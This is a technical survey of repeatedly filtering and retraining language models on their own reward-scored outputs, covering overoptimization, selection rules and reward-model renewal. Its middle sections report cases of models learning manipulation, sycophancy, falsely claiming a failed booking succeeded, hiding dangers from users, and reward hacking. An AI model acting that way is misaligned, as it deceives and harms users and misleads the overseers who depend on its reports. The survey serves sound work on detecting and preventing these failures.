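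In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiment, simulated users ranked the ten classes in a fixed order of preference, and an attacker reversed 20% of the preference labels. When the attacker chose the labels to do the most damage, average reward fell steadily and the model produced mostly the least popular classes. When the attacker chose labels at random, reward rose slightly at first and then fluctuated, with large differences between runs. Wilson and colleagues found a similar contrast between random label errors and errors linked to length. A reward model's errors are systematic but not chosen to do the most harm, so the damage from an ordinary filter probably lies between these two cases.

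*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that train on each other's outputs. It proves that the pair settles at a single stable point if each training set contains enough real data. At that stable point, adding more selected data can make a model worse by its own users' standards, because its outputs change the other model, whose outputs it then trains on.

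They showed this with two image generators, one whose users preferred warm colours and one whose users preferred cool colours. Each round used 8,000 images per model, half real and half selected. They then added 2,000 selected images for the warm model, which raised the selected share from 50% to 60%. The addition raised the warm model's reward when the cool model supplied at most 30% of the warm model's generated images. Above 30%, it lowered the reward in one setting and had little effect in another, where the two models depended heavily on each other.

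They also trained two small language models entirely on each other's data. One was meant to summarize long articles and the other to paraphrase short texts. Selection raised each model's reward on the type of text it was trained on, but barely changed it on the type it was meant to handle.

### Preferences that follow the model

The theory so far assumes that users' preferences are fixed. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, they move slightly toward the model's typical output after every round. Without anchor data, any possible output can then become a stable end point, where the model produces only that output and users prefer it. The end point reached depends on which output had an advantage at the start.

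The experiments illustrate this lock-in but provide little evidence about the effect of changing preferences. When simulated users initially preferred airplanes, the airplane share rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. Preferences moved only 1% of the way toward the model's output per round, and varying that rate mainly changed how fast preferences drifted. Ordinary selection with a nearly fixed preference would have produced much the same collapse.

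In theory, enough anchor data leads training to the same end point whatever the initial preferences. But the proof requires the share of selected data to be extremely small, less than one example in ten billion with the settings used in the experiments. When the experiments were run, a share of 10% was already small enough to keep the classes nearly balanced from both starting points.

The choice of anchor data matters as well as the amount. The researchers wanted each of four classes to keep at least 8% of the output. When the training set contained 50% real images, evenly distributed, all four classes fell short, ending at 5.9 to 7.7%. When it contained only 33% real images, but chosen to favour those classes, all four stayed above 8%. A developer could similarly give extra weight in the anchor data to the kinds of answer at risk, but would have to identify them in advance.

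### When a system changes its own inputs

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for changes that an algorithm causes in the data it later receives. These changes can be harmless or useful. For example, a collision warning that works well leads to fewer collisions. But if developers judge a news recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks, its accuracy can improve because it predicts better or because it has driven away the readers who were hard to predict.

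A filter on deployment logs might have a similar effect. The argument has four steps:

1. An answer can change what a user asks next or how the user reacts.
2. Some of these changes lead to higher scores later.
3. The filter keeps more of the answers that caused them.
4. Training on those answers makes the policy cause such changes more often.

None of the steps requires the model to plan. Each can fail, depending partly on how the developer scores the log.

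A model's answers clearly affect its users. Within a conversation, nearly every follow-up question depends on the previous answer. As evidence of longer-lasting effects, the paper on co-evolving preferences cites research in which biased AI writing assistants shifted users' opinions on the topic they were writing about, and other research in which AI assistance made people's stories more alike.

It is less clear that such changes raise scores. If the reward model stays the same, a shift in users' tastes does not change the score of a given answer to a given prompt. Users can then affect later scores only by sending different prompts, such as easier ones. Their changed tastes affect scores directly if the developer uses their reactions as the score or retrains the reward model on those reactions.

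### User feedback as the score

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in four kinds of conversation. Other language models played the users. In each iteration, the latest model talked with these users, and the researchers trained it on the ratings with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers labelled good or bad and doesn't need pairs of answers.

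The starting model was almost entirely well behaved, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few iterations. In conversations resembling therapy, the model began to encourage drug use or violence when users said they wanted it. It learned to claim that a booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea, when the booking tool failed out of the user's sight. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions.

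The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions and to treat everyone else appropriately. Filtering can overrepresent such a small group in the training set. If the filter kept the top-scoring tenth of all answers, and every answer to the 2% fell in that tenth, those answers would make up 20% of the training set. Ranking answers within each prompt avoids this, but if a prompt reveals that the user is vulnerable, the filter can still select the harmful answer to it.

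Unlike filtering, KTO also trains against the disliked answers. Preliminary runs with a variant of expert iteration, which is much closer to filtering, gave similar results. These results support the fourth step of the argument, though the detailed measurements come from KTO and the simulated users were built to be exploitable.

Two remedies had limited success. Mixing safety data into the training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the model's results on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using AI judges to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but in some settings the model learned subtler manipulation instead. A second model used as a veto also misses some problematic outputs, and repeated selection can favour the ones it misses.

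The best-known case with real users is an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The update reached all users on 25 April 2025, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't report a test that isolates the effect of the ratings. The company trained the model with reinforcement learning on a combination of reward signals, and it doesn't mention filtering logged answers in its account of the update.

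The case is good evidence that real users can reward agreement, but weak evidence that the model changed them, because they could have liked the flattering answers from the beginning. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. OpenAI was describing a gap between immediate approval and later satisfaction, which can exist even if users' preferences stay the same.

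Among the live systems with published results, Meta's heart-emoji experiment, with its repeated best-of-4 selection, comes closest to filtering by user reactions.

### Scoring single answers or whole conversations

Whether the filter keeps more of the answers that changed users depends on which answers get credit for later scores. Suppose every conversation in a log has two answers, and the policy is flattering in half the conversations and neutral in the rest. Flattery doesn't affect the score of any answer to a given prompt, but it leads users to ask an easier second question. Second answers in flattering conversations therefore score 1 on average, while all other answers average 0. All scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

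| What the developer keeps | Flattering share of kept first answers | Flattering share of kept second answers |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth of single answers | 50% | 84% |
| Top tenth of conversations, by average score | 78% | 78% |
| Best of several new answers to each prompt | 50% | 50% |

The first answer influences what the user asks next. Scoring whole conversations rewards that answer for the easier question that follows, so flattery in first answers rises from 50% to 78% in one round. Scoring each answer separately gives flattery no advantage in first answers, but flattery can still spread indirectly, because most of the kept second answers have a flattering tone and the model may learn to use that tone everywhere. Comparing new answers to the same prompt with each other removes both effects, because no answer benefits from an easier prompt.

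When a whole conversation is scored, all of the model's turns share the credit. This rewards a useful clarifying question, but it also rewards flattery that leads the user to ask something easier. Scoring an answer together with only the user's next message limits the credit to the immediate reaction, but it can still reward flattery, which often works immediately.

The four settings in the experiments by Williams and colleagues include both credit for a single answer and credit from later ratings. In the therapy and political conversations, the model gave one answer and received feedback on it. Harmful behaviour emerged there too, so scoring single answers does not prevent harm when the feedback rewards it. In another setting, simulated users asked whether to try something risky, such as smoking, then acted and continued the conversation. If they took the risk, the simulation gave them a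 good experience, and their later ratings could rise. The model learned to leave out the dangers, which made users much more likely to go ahead.

Here the model influenced what users did to produce a later reward, as the four-step argument predicts. The researchers call this setting unrealistic. The settings also differ in both topic and length, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring unit. Nobody appears to have trained the same model on the same log with both kinds of scoring and measured its influence on users.

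### Choosing between versions

Even if a developer scores only individual answers, another selection step can reward changes in users. Krueger and colleagues showed this with a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current step, but it lowers the next step's reward by a full point. A learner trained only on immediate reward should defect, and learners trained with REINFORCE did.

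The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Although each learner still trained only on immediate reward, large populations often learned to cooperate, even when replacement happened after every step and was based only on that step's reward. A learner that cooperates now usually cooperated in the previous step too, so it starts from a better position and looks more successful. The flattering second answers in the table have the same kind of advantage.

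In a simulated news service, population-based training improved click predictions faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The mix of users shifted more quickly too, usually until only one type remained. The simulation assumed that recommendations change users, so it shows that selection can speed up such changes but not how large they are in reality.

Krueger and colleagues selected whole learners rather than filtering outputs. The closest equivalent in deployment is testing several versions of an assistant on live traffic and releasing the one with the best user metrics. Meta ran week-long tests of this kind, and OpenAI tested the sycophantic GPT-4o on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. A version that gradually makes its users easier to please has an advantage in such a test, and the advantage grows the longer the test runs.

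The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any change a learner causes benefits another learner instead. For an assistant, this would mean assigning each new conversation to a random version of the assistant instead of keeping a user on one version for a week. Swapping reduced cooperation in the simple game to nearly the level without population-based training, but it didn't work in the simulated news service.

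## Checking each round and deciding when to stop

If a model learns to reproduce high-scoring answers, its reward-model score rises whether the reward model is good or bad, so the score can't show whether a round has helped. Developers need other evidence before they deploy the new version and its outputs start filling the log for the next round.

### Blind comparisons with earlier versions

Before the first round, the developer sets aside a random sample of user prompts and keeps it out of training. The developer also doesn't filter the sample by score, because that would leave mostly the kinds of prompt that already score well. After each round, the starting model, the previous version and the new version answer these prompts. Annotators see two answers at a time, in random order and without knowing which version wrote which, and pick the better one.

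How many comparisons this takes depends on how small a change the developer wants to detect. If the new version's true win rate is p, a two-sided test at the 5% level will distinguish it from 50% in four cases out of five (80% power) when the number of comparisons is

n = [ (0.98 + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]²

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 190 |
| 55% | about 780 |
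| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 51% | about 19,600 |

Detecting a loss takes as many comparisons as detecting a gain of the same size. The formula assumes a different prompt for each comparison. Three annotators judging the same pair of answers give less information than one annotator judging three pairs.

Small losses can therefore go undetected while they add up. For example, over five rounds, each version might win only 48% of comparisons with its predecessor. With 780 comparisons per round, the test has about a 20% chance of detecting the loss in any one round and a one-in-three chance of missing all five. If the losses add up as in the Bradley–Terry formula, the fifth version wins only 40% of comparisons with the starting model. A test of the same size against the starting model has a 92% chance of detecting the decline after three rounds and is almost certain to detect it after five.

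If each new version is compared only with the starting model, an early gain can hide a later decline. For example, if the first version wins 60% of comparisons with the starting model and the next two each win 48% against the version before them, the third still beats the starting model 56% of the time. The developer should also compare each new version with the best earlier one.

Finding no significant loss is a weak reason to continue. With 780 comparisons, the margin of error is plus or minus 3.5 points, so an observed win rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate of 46.5%. Early rounds tend to provide most of the gain, so a cautious developer might choose to continue only after a round that clearly improved the model. A developer who follows this rule will sometimes miss a small real gain.

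Win rates are also a poor measure of rare harm. A behaviour that occurs in one answer in 1,000 has a 46% chance of not appearing in 780 answers, and a round of best-of-4 can make it four times as common. The developer needs separate prompts that test for known risks, such as ones where a booking tool fails or a user wants encouragement to do something dangerous.

### Why two reward models can share an error

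People can't judge every checkpoint, but a second reward model can score all the answers to the test prompts. It should be built from a different base model and trained on different preference data than the reward model used for filtering. The developer should not use the second model to choose answers or checkpoints, because the process would then optimize for its score too.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much the base model matters. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and trained five reward models from each copy on the same data. The 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary held-out comparisons. On a summarization task, for example, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

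The reward models disagreed much more about answers that one of them had selected than about other answers. Models built on the same pretrained copy as the selecting model scored its chosen answers higher than models built on other copies did. Two models from different copies picked a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. A second reward model that shares the first one's base will therefore tend to overrate the same answers.

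Reward models built on different base models can still share errors, because they can all learn the same wrong pattern from the preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant by reinforcement learning against an ensemble of five reward models with different pretraining. About half of the assistant's answers ended up containing lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. In a similar experiment, summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source text. The ensemble didn't prevent either change, because all five models scored these features highly. They had learned a weak association from ordinary answers and extended it in the same direction to extreme ones.

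The choice of evaluator matters for the same reason. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated answers with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data, and with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on that data. PaLM 2 judged each pair of answers eight times in each order, and the majority decided the winner. The win rate fell as KL divergence rose in more cases under PaLM 2's judgments than under the T5 model's.

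*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that averaging more and more reward models removes their independent errors but leaves any error they share. If half of the error variance is shared, averaging five models leaves 60% of a single model's error variance, and adding more can't bring it below 50%. Because the second model may share errors with the first, a rise in its score is only weak evidence that the answers have improved, but a fall is a good reason to stop.

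### Reading the other measurements

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Proxy score rises, human win rate stays flat | The filter is selecting features that raise the score without improving the answers |
| Proxy score rises, second reward model's score falls | The selecting model has an error that the second one doesn't share |
| Both scores rise, human win rate falls | The two reward models share an error |
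| The reward model agrees with people less often on current answers | The answers have moved away from its training data, or have become harder to tell apart |
| Answers grow longer or use more lists, win rate stays flat | The reward model favours a style |
| Repeated answers to one prompt become nearly identical | The policy is losing variety, and the next round will have less to choose from |
| One type of prompt takes up more of the kept data | The cut-off is selecting prompts as well as answers |
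| KL divergence rises faster than the selection rule allows | Training is changing the policy in ways that the filter did not select, for example by overfitting |

To measure how well the reward model agrees with people, the developer has annotators compare pairs of answers from the current version and counts how often the reward model picks the same winner. If agreement falls from 75% to 65%, the reward model may be failing, or the answers may all now be about equally good. The annotators' agreement with one another helps to show which explanation is right. If it stays at 72%, people can still see differences that the reward model misjudges. If it falls too, the answers have probably become more alike in quality. About 330 comparisons per round are enough to detect a drop from 75% to 65%.

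Growing disagreement between two reward models can also serve as a warning, and measuring it requires no new human labels. During reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues regularly sampled five summaries of each text and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training continued, and it fell most when the KL penalty was weak.

Keeping the top tenth of answers to each prompt should add at most 2.3 nats of KL divergence per round. A much smaller increase means that the policy has not fully learned the kept answers. The developer can also set a KL limit for stopping based on an earlier run that used the same training method. Aouad and colleagues recommend a limit that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. If true reward peaked at 4 nats with 50,000 comparisons, the limit might be 1.4 nats (log 4) higher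 with 200,000. This estimate is useful for planning, but it doesn't replace the human comparisons.

### Softer selection

When the warning signs are mild, the developer can select less strictly. The table below shows figures for one round on one prompt, assuming training fits the selected answers exactly. The last column gives the share of starting answers that an average selected answer outscores.

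| Rule | KL in nats | Average percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 2.30 | 95 |
| Top quarter | 1.39 | 88 |
| Top half | 0.69 | 75 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.64 | 80 |
| Best-of-Poisson, 4 answers on average | 0.49 | 77 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.19 | 67 |

Best-of-4 reaches a higher percentile than keeping the top half and diverges slightly less, so it is the better choice if the log has several answers per prompt.

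*Soft best-of-n* draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the score. For four answers scoring 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, β = 0.2 gives them chances of 63%, 23%, 9% and 5%. With β = 0.5, the chances are 40%, 27%, 18% and 15%. (Some papers use the inverse of β as the parameter, so a larger value there means stricter selection.)

Under plain best-of-n, a larger n always makes selection stricter. Aminian and colleagues prove that when scores lie between 0 and R, soft best-of-n has a KL divergence of at most

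log [ n / (1 + (n − 1) · e^(−R/β)) ]

which never exceeds R/β, however large n becomes. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.5, one round can't move the policy more than 2 nats. Extra candidates only bring the result closer to the ideal distribution for that β. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For β = 0.5 it is less than 0.09 nats with 16 candidates, but for β = 0.1 the bound says nothing useful until n reaches the thousands.

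Aminian and colleagues compared plain best-of-n with soft selection on a 1-billion-parameter model, using another language model to judge true quality. With a weak reward model, plain best-of-n got worse at large n, and soft selection reduced the decline. In their theory, plain best-of-n does better when the reward model is accurate.

*Best-of-Poisson*, from Khalaf and colleagues, draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, generates that many answers and keeps the best. With μ = 3, it generates four answers per prompt on average, but 5% of prompts get only one, which it keeps whatever the score. Even the lowest-scoring answers therefore retain 5% of their original probability, whereas best-of-4 almost eliminates them. Khalaf and colleagues calculate that, for uniformly distributed scores, the method's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the minimum needed to achieve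 the same average score.

Softer filtering rules slow the accumulation of selection over rounds but don't stop it. Five rounds of best-of-2 still add up to as much selection as one round of best-of-32. Softer rules mainly help by letting the developer check the model more often along the way.

### The hacking threshold

Khalaf and colleagues call the selection strength at which overoptimization begins the *hacking threshold*. In 2025 they proved that, under best-of-n and best-of-Poisson, true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger, provided that average true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. A simple numerical search can then find the best selection strength.

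With Q(u) again the average true reward of answers at percentile u of the proxy score, the threshold for best-of-n is the n at which

∫ Q(u) · (1 + n · log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1

The factor 1 + n · log u is negative below the percentile e^(−1/n) and positive above it. A small increase in n therefore moves probability from answers below that percentile to answers above it. At the threshold, the resulting gain and loss in true reward cancel out.

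For example, let Q(u) = u − u⁹/2. Quality rises up to the 83rd percentile and falls beyond it. The average true reward is 0.45 without selection, 0.65 with best-of-4, 0.66 at the threshold of n = 6, 0.62 with best-of-16 and 0.55 with best-of-64. Two ideal rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to one round of best-of-16, so a second round would lower the average from 0.65 to 0.62, and the developer should stop after the first.

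The tuning method, HedgeTune, solves this equation, or the matching one for best-of-Poisson or soft best-of-n. In a test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy score misleading for only the top 5% of answers. From about n = 50, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues also trained small proxy reward models on preferences from a gold model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels flipped, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. HedgeTune found the peak in cases where true reward rose and then fell, but the best setting was no selection when the proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout.

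HedgeTune needs answers with both a proxy score and a true score. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting the true scores from a stronger but expensive reward model or an AI judge, but either may share the proxy's errors. Human ratings are safer but scarce among the answers with the highest proxy scores, where they matter most. Three rounds of keeping the top tenth would select the top 0.1% of answers, and a random sample of 1,000 rated answers contains about one of these. The developer should rate extra high-scoring answers and correct for the oversampling in the calculation.

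Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer a related forecast for selection by exponentiated score. The developer weights each starting-model answer by e^(r/β), where r is its reward-model score, and the weighted average of the true scores estimates the true reward that ideal training would produce. Because t rounds with parameter β are equivalent to one round with β/t, a single set of rated answers can forecast several rounds. In their experiments, which used the same reward for selection and measurement, the estimates usually settled with fewer than 1,000 answers per prompt. They settled more slowly for small β, when a few answers receive most of the weight. Both forecasts assume that the trained policy produces only answers the starting model could already give, so the developer still has to test the trained model.

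### Pessimistic selection

A *pessimistic* rule gives less credit to a high score when there is little reason to trust it. Huang and colleagues limit how far selection can raise the probability of an answer that the starting model rarely gives. Their rule multiplies each answer's original probability by

max(0, (r − c) / β)

where the cut-off c makes the new probabilities sum to one. For the four answers scoring 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, β = 0.1 gives c = 0.4. The multipliers are 3, 1, 0 and 0, so the rule picks the first answer 75% of the time and the second 25%.

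The multiplier grows linearly with the score rather than exponentially, and its ceiling depends on β, not on the number of candidates. Under best-of-n, drawing more answers also raises the chance of selecting one that the reward model has, in a rare error, scored too high. Huang and colleagues prove that, with the right β, their rule does as well as any rule can in the worst case, up to a constant factor. Its shortfall is proportional to the reward model's error ε, while that of best-of-n can be proportional to ε^(2/3) even at the ideal n. If ε is 0.001, and ignoring the other factors, the shortfall is 0.001 for their rule and 0.01 for best-of-n. The right β depends on quantities that the developer usually doesn't know.

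In their experiments, the pessimistic rule outperformed best-of-n mainly when the reward model was weak. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, with 8,192 candidates per problem and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n was 5.6% less accurate than the policy without selection, while the pessimistic rule was 0.9% more accurate. With the two strongest reward models, both rules gained 12 to 13%. Many of the differences on other tests were not statistically significant, even though the researchers had picked the best β for each case.

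Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this rule too conservative, because it penalizes every unusual answer equally, including those the reward model scores correctly. (Block is an author of both papers.) They instead train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network's prediction error is larger for unfamiliar answers, and they subtract a multiple of it from the score.

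| Percentage correct, best of 512 answers | Reward model | Reward model minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best. Part of the advantage may come from formatting. On one problem, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format, and subtracting the penalty moved it to 996th place. On another, the penalty raised a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th place to first.

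These experiments selected answers without training on them. Over several rounds of training, a penalty for unfamiliar answers could speed up the loss of variety. If the developer retrains the predictor on each new version's outputs, answers that were overrated in the last round will start to look familiar, and the penalty will stop discouraging them. Training the predictor once, on the starting model's answers, avoids this.

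### A decision over four rounds

Suppose a developer runs rounds of best-of-4 with the same reward model throughout. After each round, annotators compare the current version with the previous version 780 times and with the starting model another 780 times. They also compare 400 pairs of answers from the current version, to measure how often the reward model agrees with them. The figures are invented, and the two scores are in standard deviations above the starting model.

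| Round | Proxy score | Second reward model | Wins against previous | Wins against starting model | Agreement with people | KL in nats | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – | 74% | 0 | 210 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 60% | 60% | 73% | 0.6 | 225 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 54% | 64% | 71% | 1.7 | 250 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 49% | 63% | 62% | 3.0 | 330 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 47% | 59% | 56% | 4.4 | 430 |

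Round 1 is a clear gain. Round 2 is a smaller one, but its 54% win rate is still outside the 3.5-point margin, and agreement with people has barely changed. The developer continues after both rounds.

Round 3 is the place to stop. The proxy score has risen by half a standard deviation with no visible benefit to people, and answers are a third longer. The reward model now matches the annotators' judgments only 62% of the time, though the annotators agree with one another as often as before. The second reward model's score is still rising slightly, perhaps because it also gives higher scores to long answers. A developer who looked only at the two win-rate columns might continue, because 49% is not a significant loss and the new version still beats the starting model easily.

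If the developer ran round 4 anyway, its 47% win rate against round 3 would again fall within the margin of error. In a direct comparison with round 2, the best earlier version, round 4 would win 359 of 780 comparisons, or 46%, which is a statistically significant loss.

The developer should release the version from round 2. Repeating round 3 from that version with best-of-2 would add about half as much KL divergence, but confirming a gain of one or two points would take thousands more comparisons. Further progress probably depends on retraining the reward model on current answers.

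## Renewing the reward model and restarting the policy

A reward model's mistakes remain however cautiously the developer selects outputs with it. Correcting them requires new information about what people prefer, and the most direct source is new human comparisons of the current model's answers.

### What new comparisons add

In an earlier example, a prompt had three possible answers, and the reward model gave the worst one the highest score. Four rounds of best-of-4 raised that answer's share from 2% to 99%. More filtering could not have exposed the mistake, because the reward model would have kept ranking the answers the same way. An annotator who saw the best and worst answers side by side would usually pick the best, but the starting model seldom produces that pair. The table shows how many of 1,000 comparisons on such prompts would pair the best answer with the worst.

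| Rounds completed | Both answers from the current policy | One from the current policy, one from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 134 | 55 |
| 2 | 400 | 150 |
| 3 | 398 | 361 |
| 4 | 11 | 487 |

After two rounds, the same labelling budget yields 20 times as many useful comparisons as at the start, because selection has made the worst answer, which the reward model overrates, common. After four rounds, both answers in nearly every pair from the current policy are this worst answer, so the reward model learns nothing from comparing them. A developer who renews the reward model late should therefore compare current answers with older ones.

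A cheaper option is to reuse the old comparisons with new weights. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) repeatedly retrain the reward model with importance weights, which give more influence to comparisons between answers that the current policy is likely to write. This takes no new labels or samples, and it improved the final policy on summarization and chatbot data. In the example, the 20 useful comparisons collected at the start would each count about 20 times after two rounds. Together they would have the influence of 400 comparisons but still carry the labelling noise of 20. Reweighting also can't help with answers that the old comparisons don't contain.

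### A formula for repeated renewal

Gao and colleagues estimated what renewal is worth for reinforcement learning. Their law for a single reward model gives a true reward of d(α − β log d), with d again the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose the developer covers the same distance in k iterations, each with a newly trained reward model. Each iteration covers d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding up k of these gives

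R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Renewing the reward model therefore adds β · d · log k to the true reward. With α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 8, the true reward is 1.35 with a single reward model, already below its peak of 1.79, and 5.78 with four iterations over the same distance.

The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every iteration and that the distances d add up. The first assumption implies that the highest reachable reward grows in proportion to k, which can't continue for long if answers have limited room to improve. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail beyond some number of iterations. The second assumption comes from how KL divergence grew in their reinforcement-learning runs, and it doesn't fit ideal top-fraction filtering, where the KL divergences themselves add up. Four rounds of keeping the top tenth reach d = 3.0, while adding the four distances would give 6.1.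 The formula is a reason to expect renewal to help, but a developer who filters can't use it to forecast how much.

Renewal doesn't change the α term, so the loss from independent noise in the scores remains. A larger set of comparisons can reduce that noise, but the formula doesn't include this benefit. Renewal also doesn't correct annotators' mistakes. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Annotators making new comparisons from the same viewpoint would have rewarded the same trick.

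### Four iterations with a gold reward model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested renewal directly. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. Each of four iterations had the same steps:

1. The latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled the better one.
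2. The researchers trained a new proxy reward model, always from the same initial checkpoint.
3. They optimized a policy against it with 6,000 steps of PPO.
4. They measured gold and proxy scores on 2,000 prompts that they had kept out of training.

They varied three choices and ran most combinations with eight random seeds.

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for the new reward model | Latest 1,000; all so far; a mixed sample of constant size | Using all worked best |
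| Reward to optimize | Latest model; average or minimum of all models' scores; one model with averaged parameters | Little difference with 70-million-parameter models |
| Where the policy starts | Starting model; latest policy; a point between the previous iteration's initial and final policies | The starting model was the most reliable |

The advantage of pooling all comparisons was clearest between 50 and 200 nats of KL divergence. Beyond about 200 nats, the first iteration's gold score collapsed below zero, while fourth-iteration scores stayed above zero with all three ways of choosing comparisons.

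Newer comparisons and a larger number of them both contribute to this improvement. A reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons did much better in the fourth iteration than one trained on 1,000 in the first, so comparisons on current answers help even when their number stays the same. Pooling also increases the number, to 4,000 by the fourth iteration. Mixing old and new comparisons without increasing the total was only slightly better than using the latest ones, so most of pooling's extra benefit probably comes from having more data. Pooling also makes training longer. With one pass through the data per iteration, four iterations involve processing 10,000 comparisons in total, compared with 4,000 when using only the latest.

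Gains faded after three iterations, and slight overoptimization remained after four. Policies that continued from the previous version often failed to recover once they had overoptimized. Their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth iterations, even though each iteration used a new reward model. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the answers. Starting partway between the original policy and the latest one gave steady improvement on average, but it didn't recover the worst runs or match a full restart. Larger reward models narrowed the differences. With 160 million parameters, using the average or minimum of several models' scores gave results close to those from pooled data by the fourth iteration.

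All of these policies learned through PPO, not filtering. The advice on comparisons probably applies to filtering too, because a reward model learns from comparisons in the same way however the developer uses its scores. The number of useful iterations may differ, though. The PPO runs moved the policy hundreds of nats, while an ideal round of top-tenth filtering moves it 2.3, so a developer who filters might need to renew the reward model less often. Testing this would require a filtering experiment with the same gold model and the same choices.

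Recovery is probably difficult here too, since a filter can only select from what the policy writes. In the three-answer example, the best answer's share is about 0.6% after four rounds with the flawed reward model. If the developer then corrects the reward model completely, the next four rounds of best-of-4 raise that share to 2%, 9%, 31% and 77%. If the developer had instead gone back to the starting model, one round with the corrected reward model would have raised the share to 93%.

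### When renewal is slow or repeats the error

A comparison records which answer is better but not why. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, show how this can undermine the renewal of a reward model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write good answers that mentioned "AI" and poor answers that didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers by quality. The keyword appeared only in the preferred answer in 41% of pairs and only in the rejected one in 0.1%. A reward model trained on these pairs favoured the answer with the keyword in 77% of tests where the two answers were otherwise similar.

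The researchers then renewed the reward model in much the way Wolf and colleagues recommend. They collected the best policy's answers to 2,560 new prompts, pooled the comparisons and restarted the policy from the initial model. The keyword spread as fast in the second and third iterations as in the first, and more slowly in the fourth. Only the fifth iteration largely suppressed it, but quality also improved more slowly. Almost every answer contained the keyword by the time the researchers collected new comparisons, so most of the new pairs had it in both answers and diluted the earlier evidence in its favour without providing any against it.

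This is an artificial case, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training links quality so closely to an unwanted habit. They tested for bias with pairs of answers that had similar content but only one of which contained the keyword. GPT-4.1 preferred the answer without the keyword in 79% of the pairs. They didn't try such pairs as training data, but a developer who notices a habit spreading through the log could write pairs in which only one answer shows the habit and send them to annotators.

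In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue that retraining the reward model on answers that exploit its errors can even reinforce those errors. Their small simulations suggest that this is most likely when the reward model is too simple to represent what people want. They propose correcting each answer's score for how training on that answer would change the reward model. One version estimates the correction from the two latest reward-model checkpoints. In its simplest form, if an answer's score falls from 2.0 to 1.4 after retraining, the reward model was probably overrating it, so the filter subtracts a multiple of the 0.6 drop.

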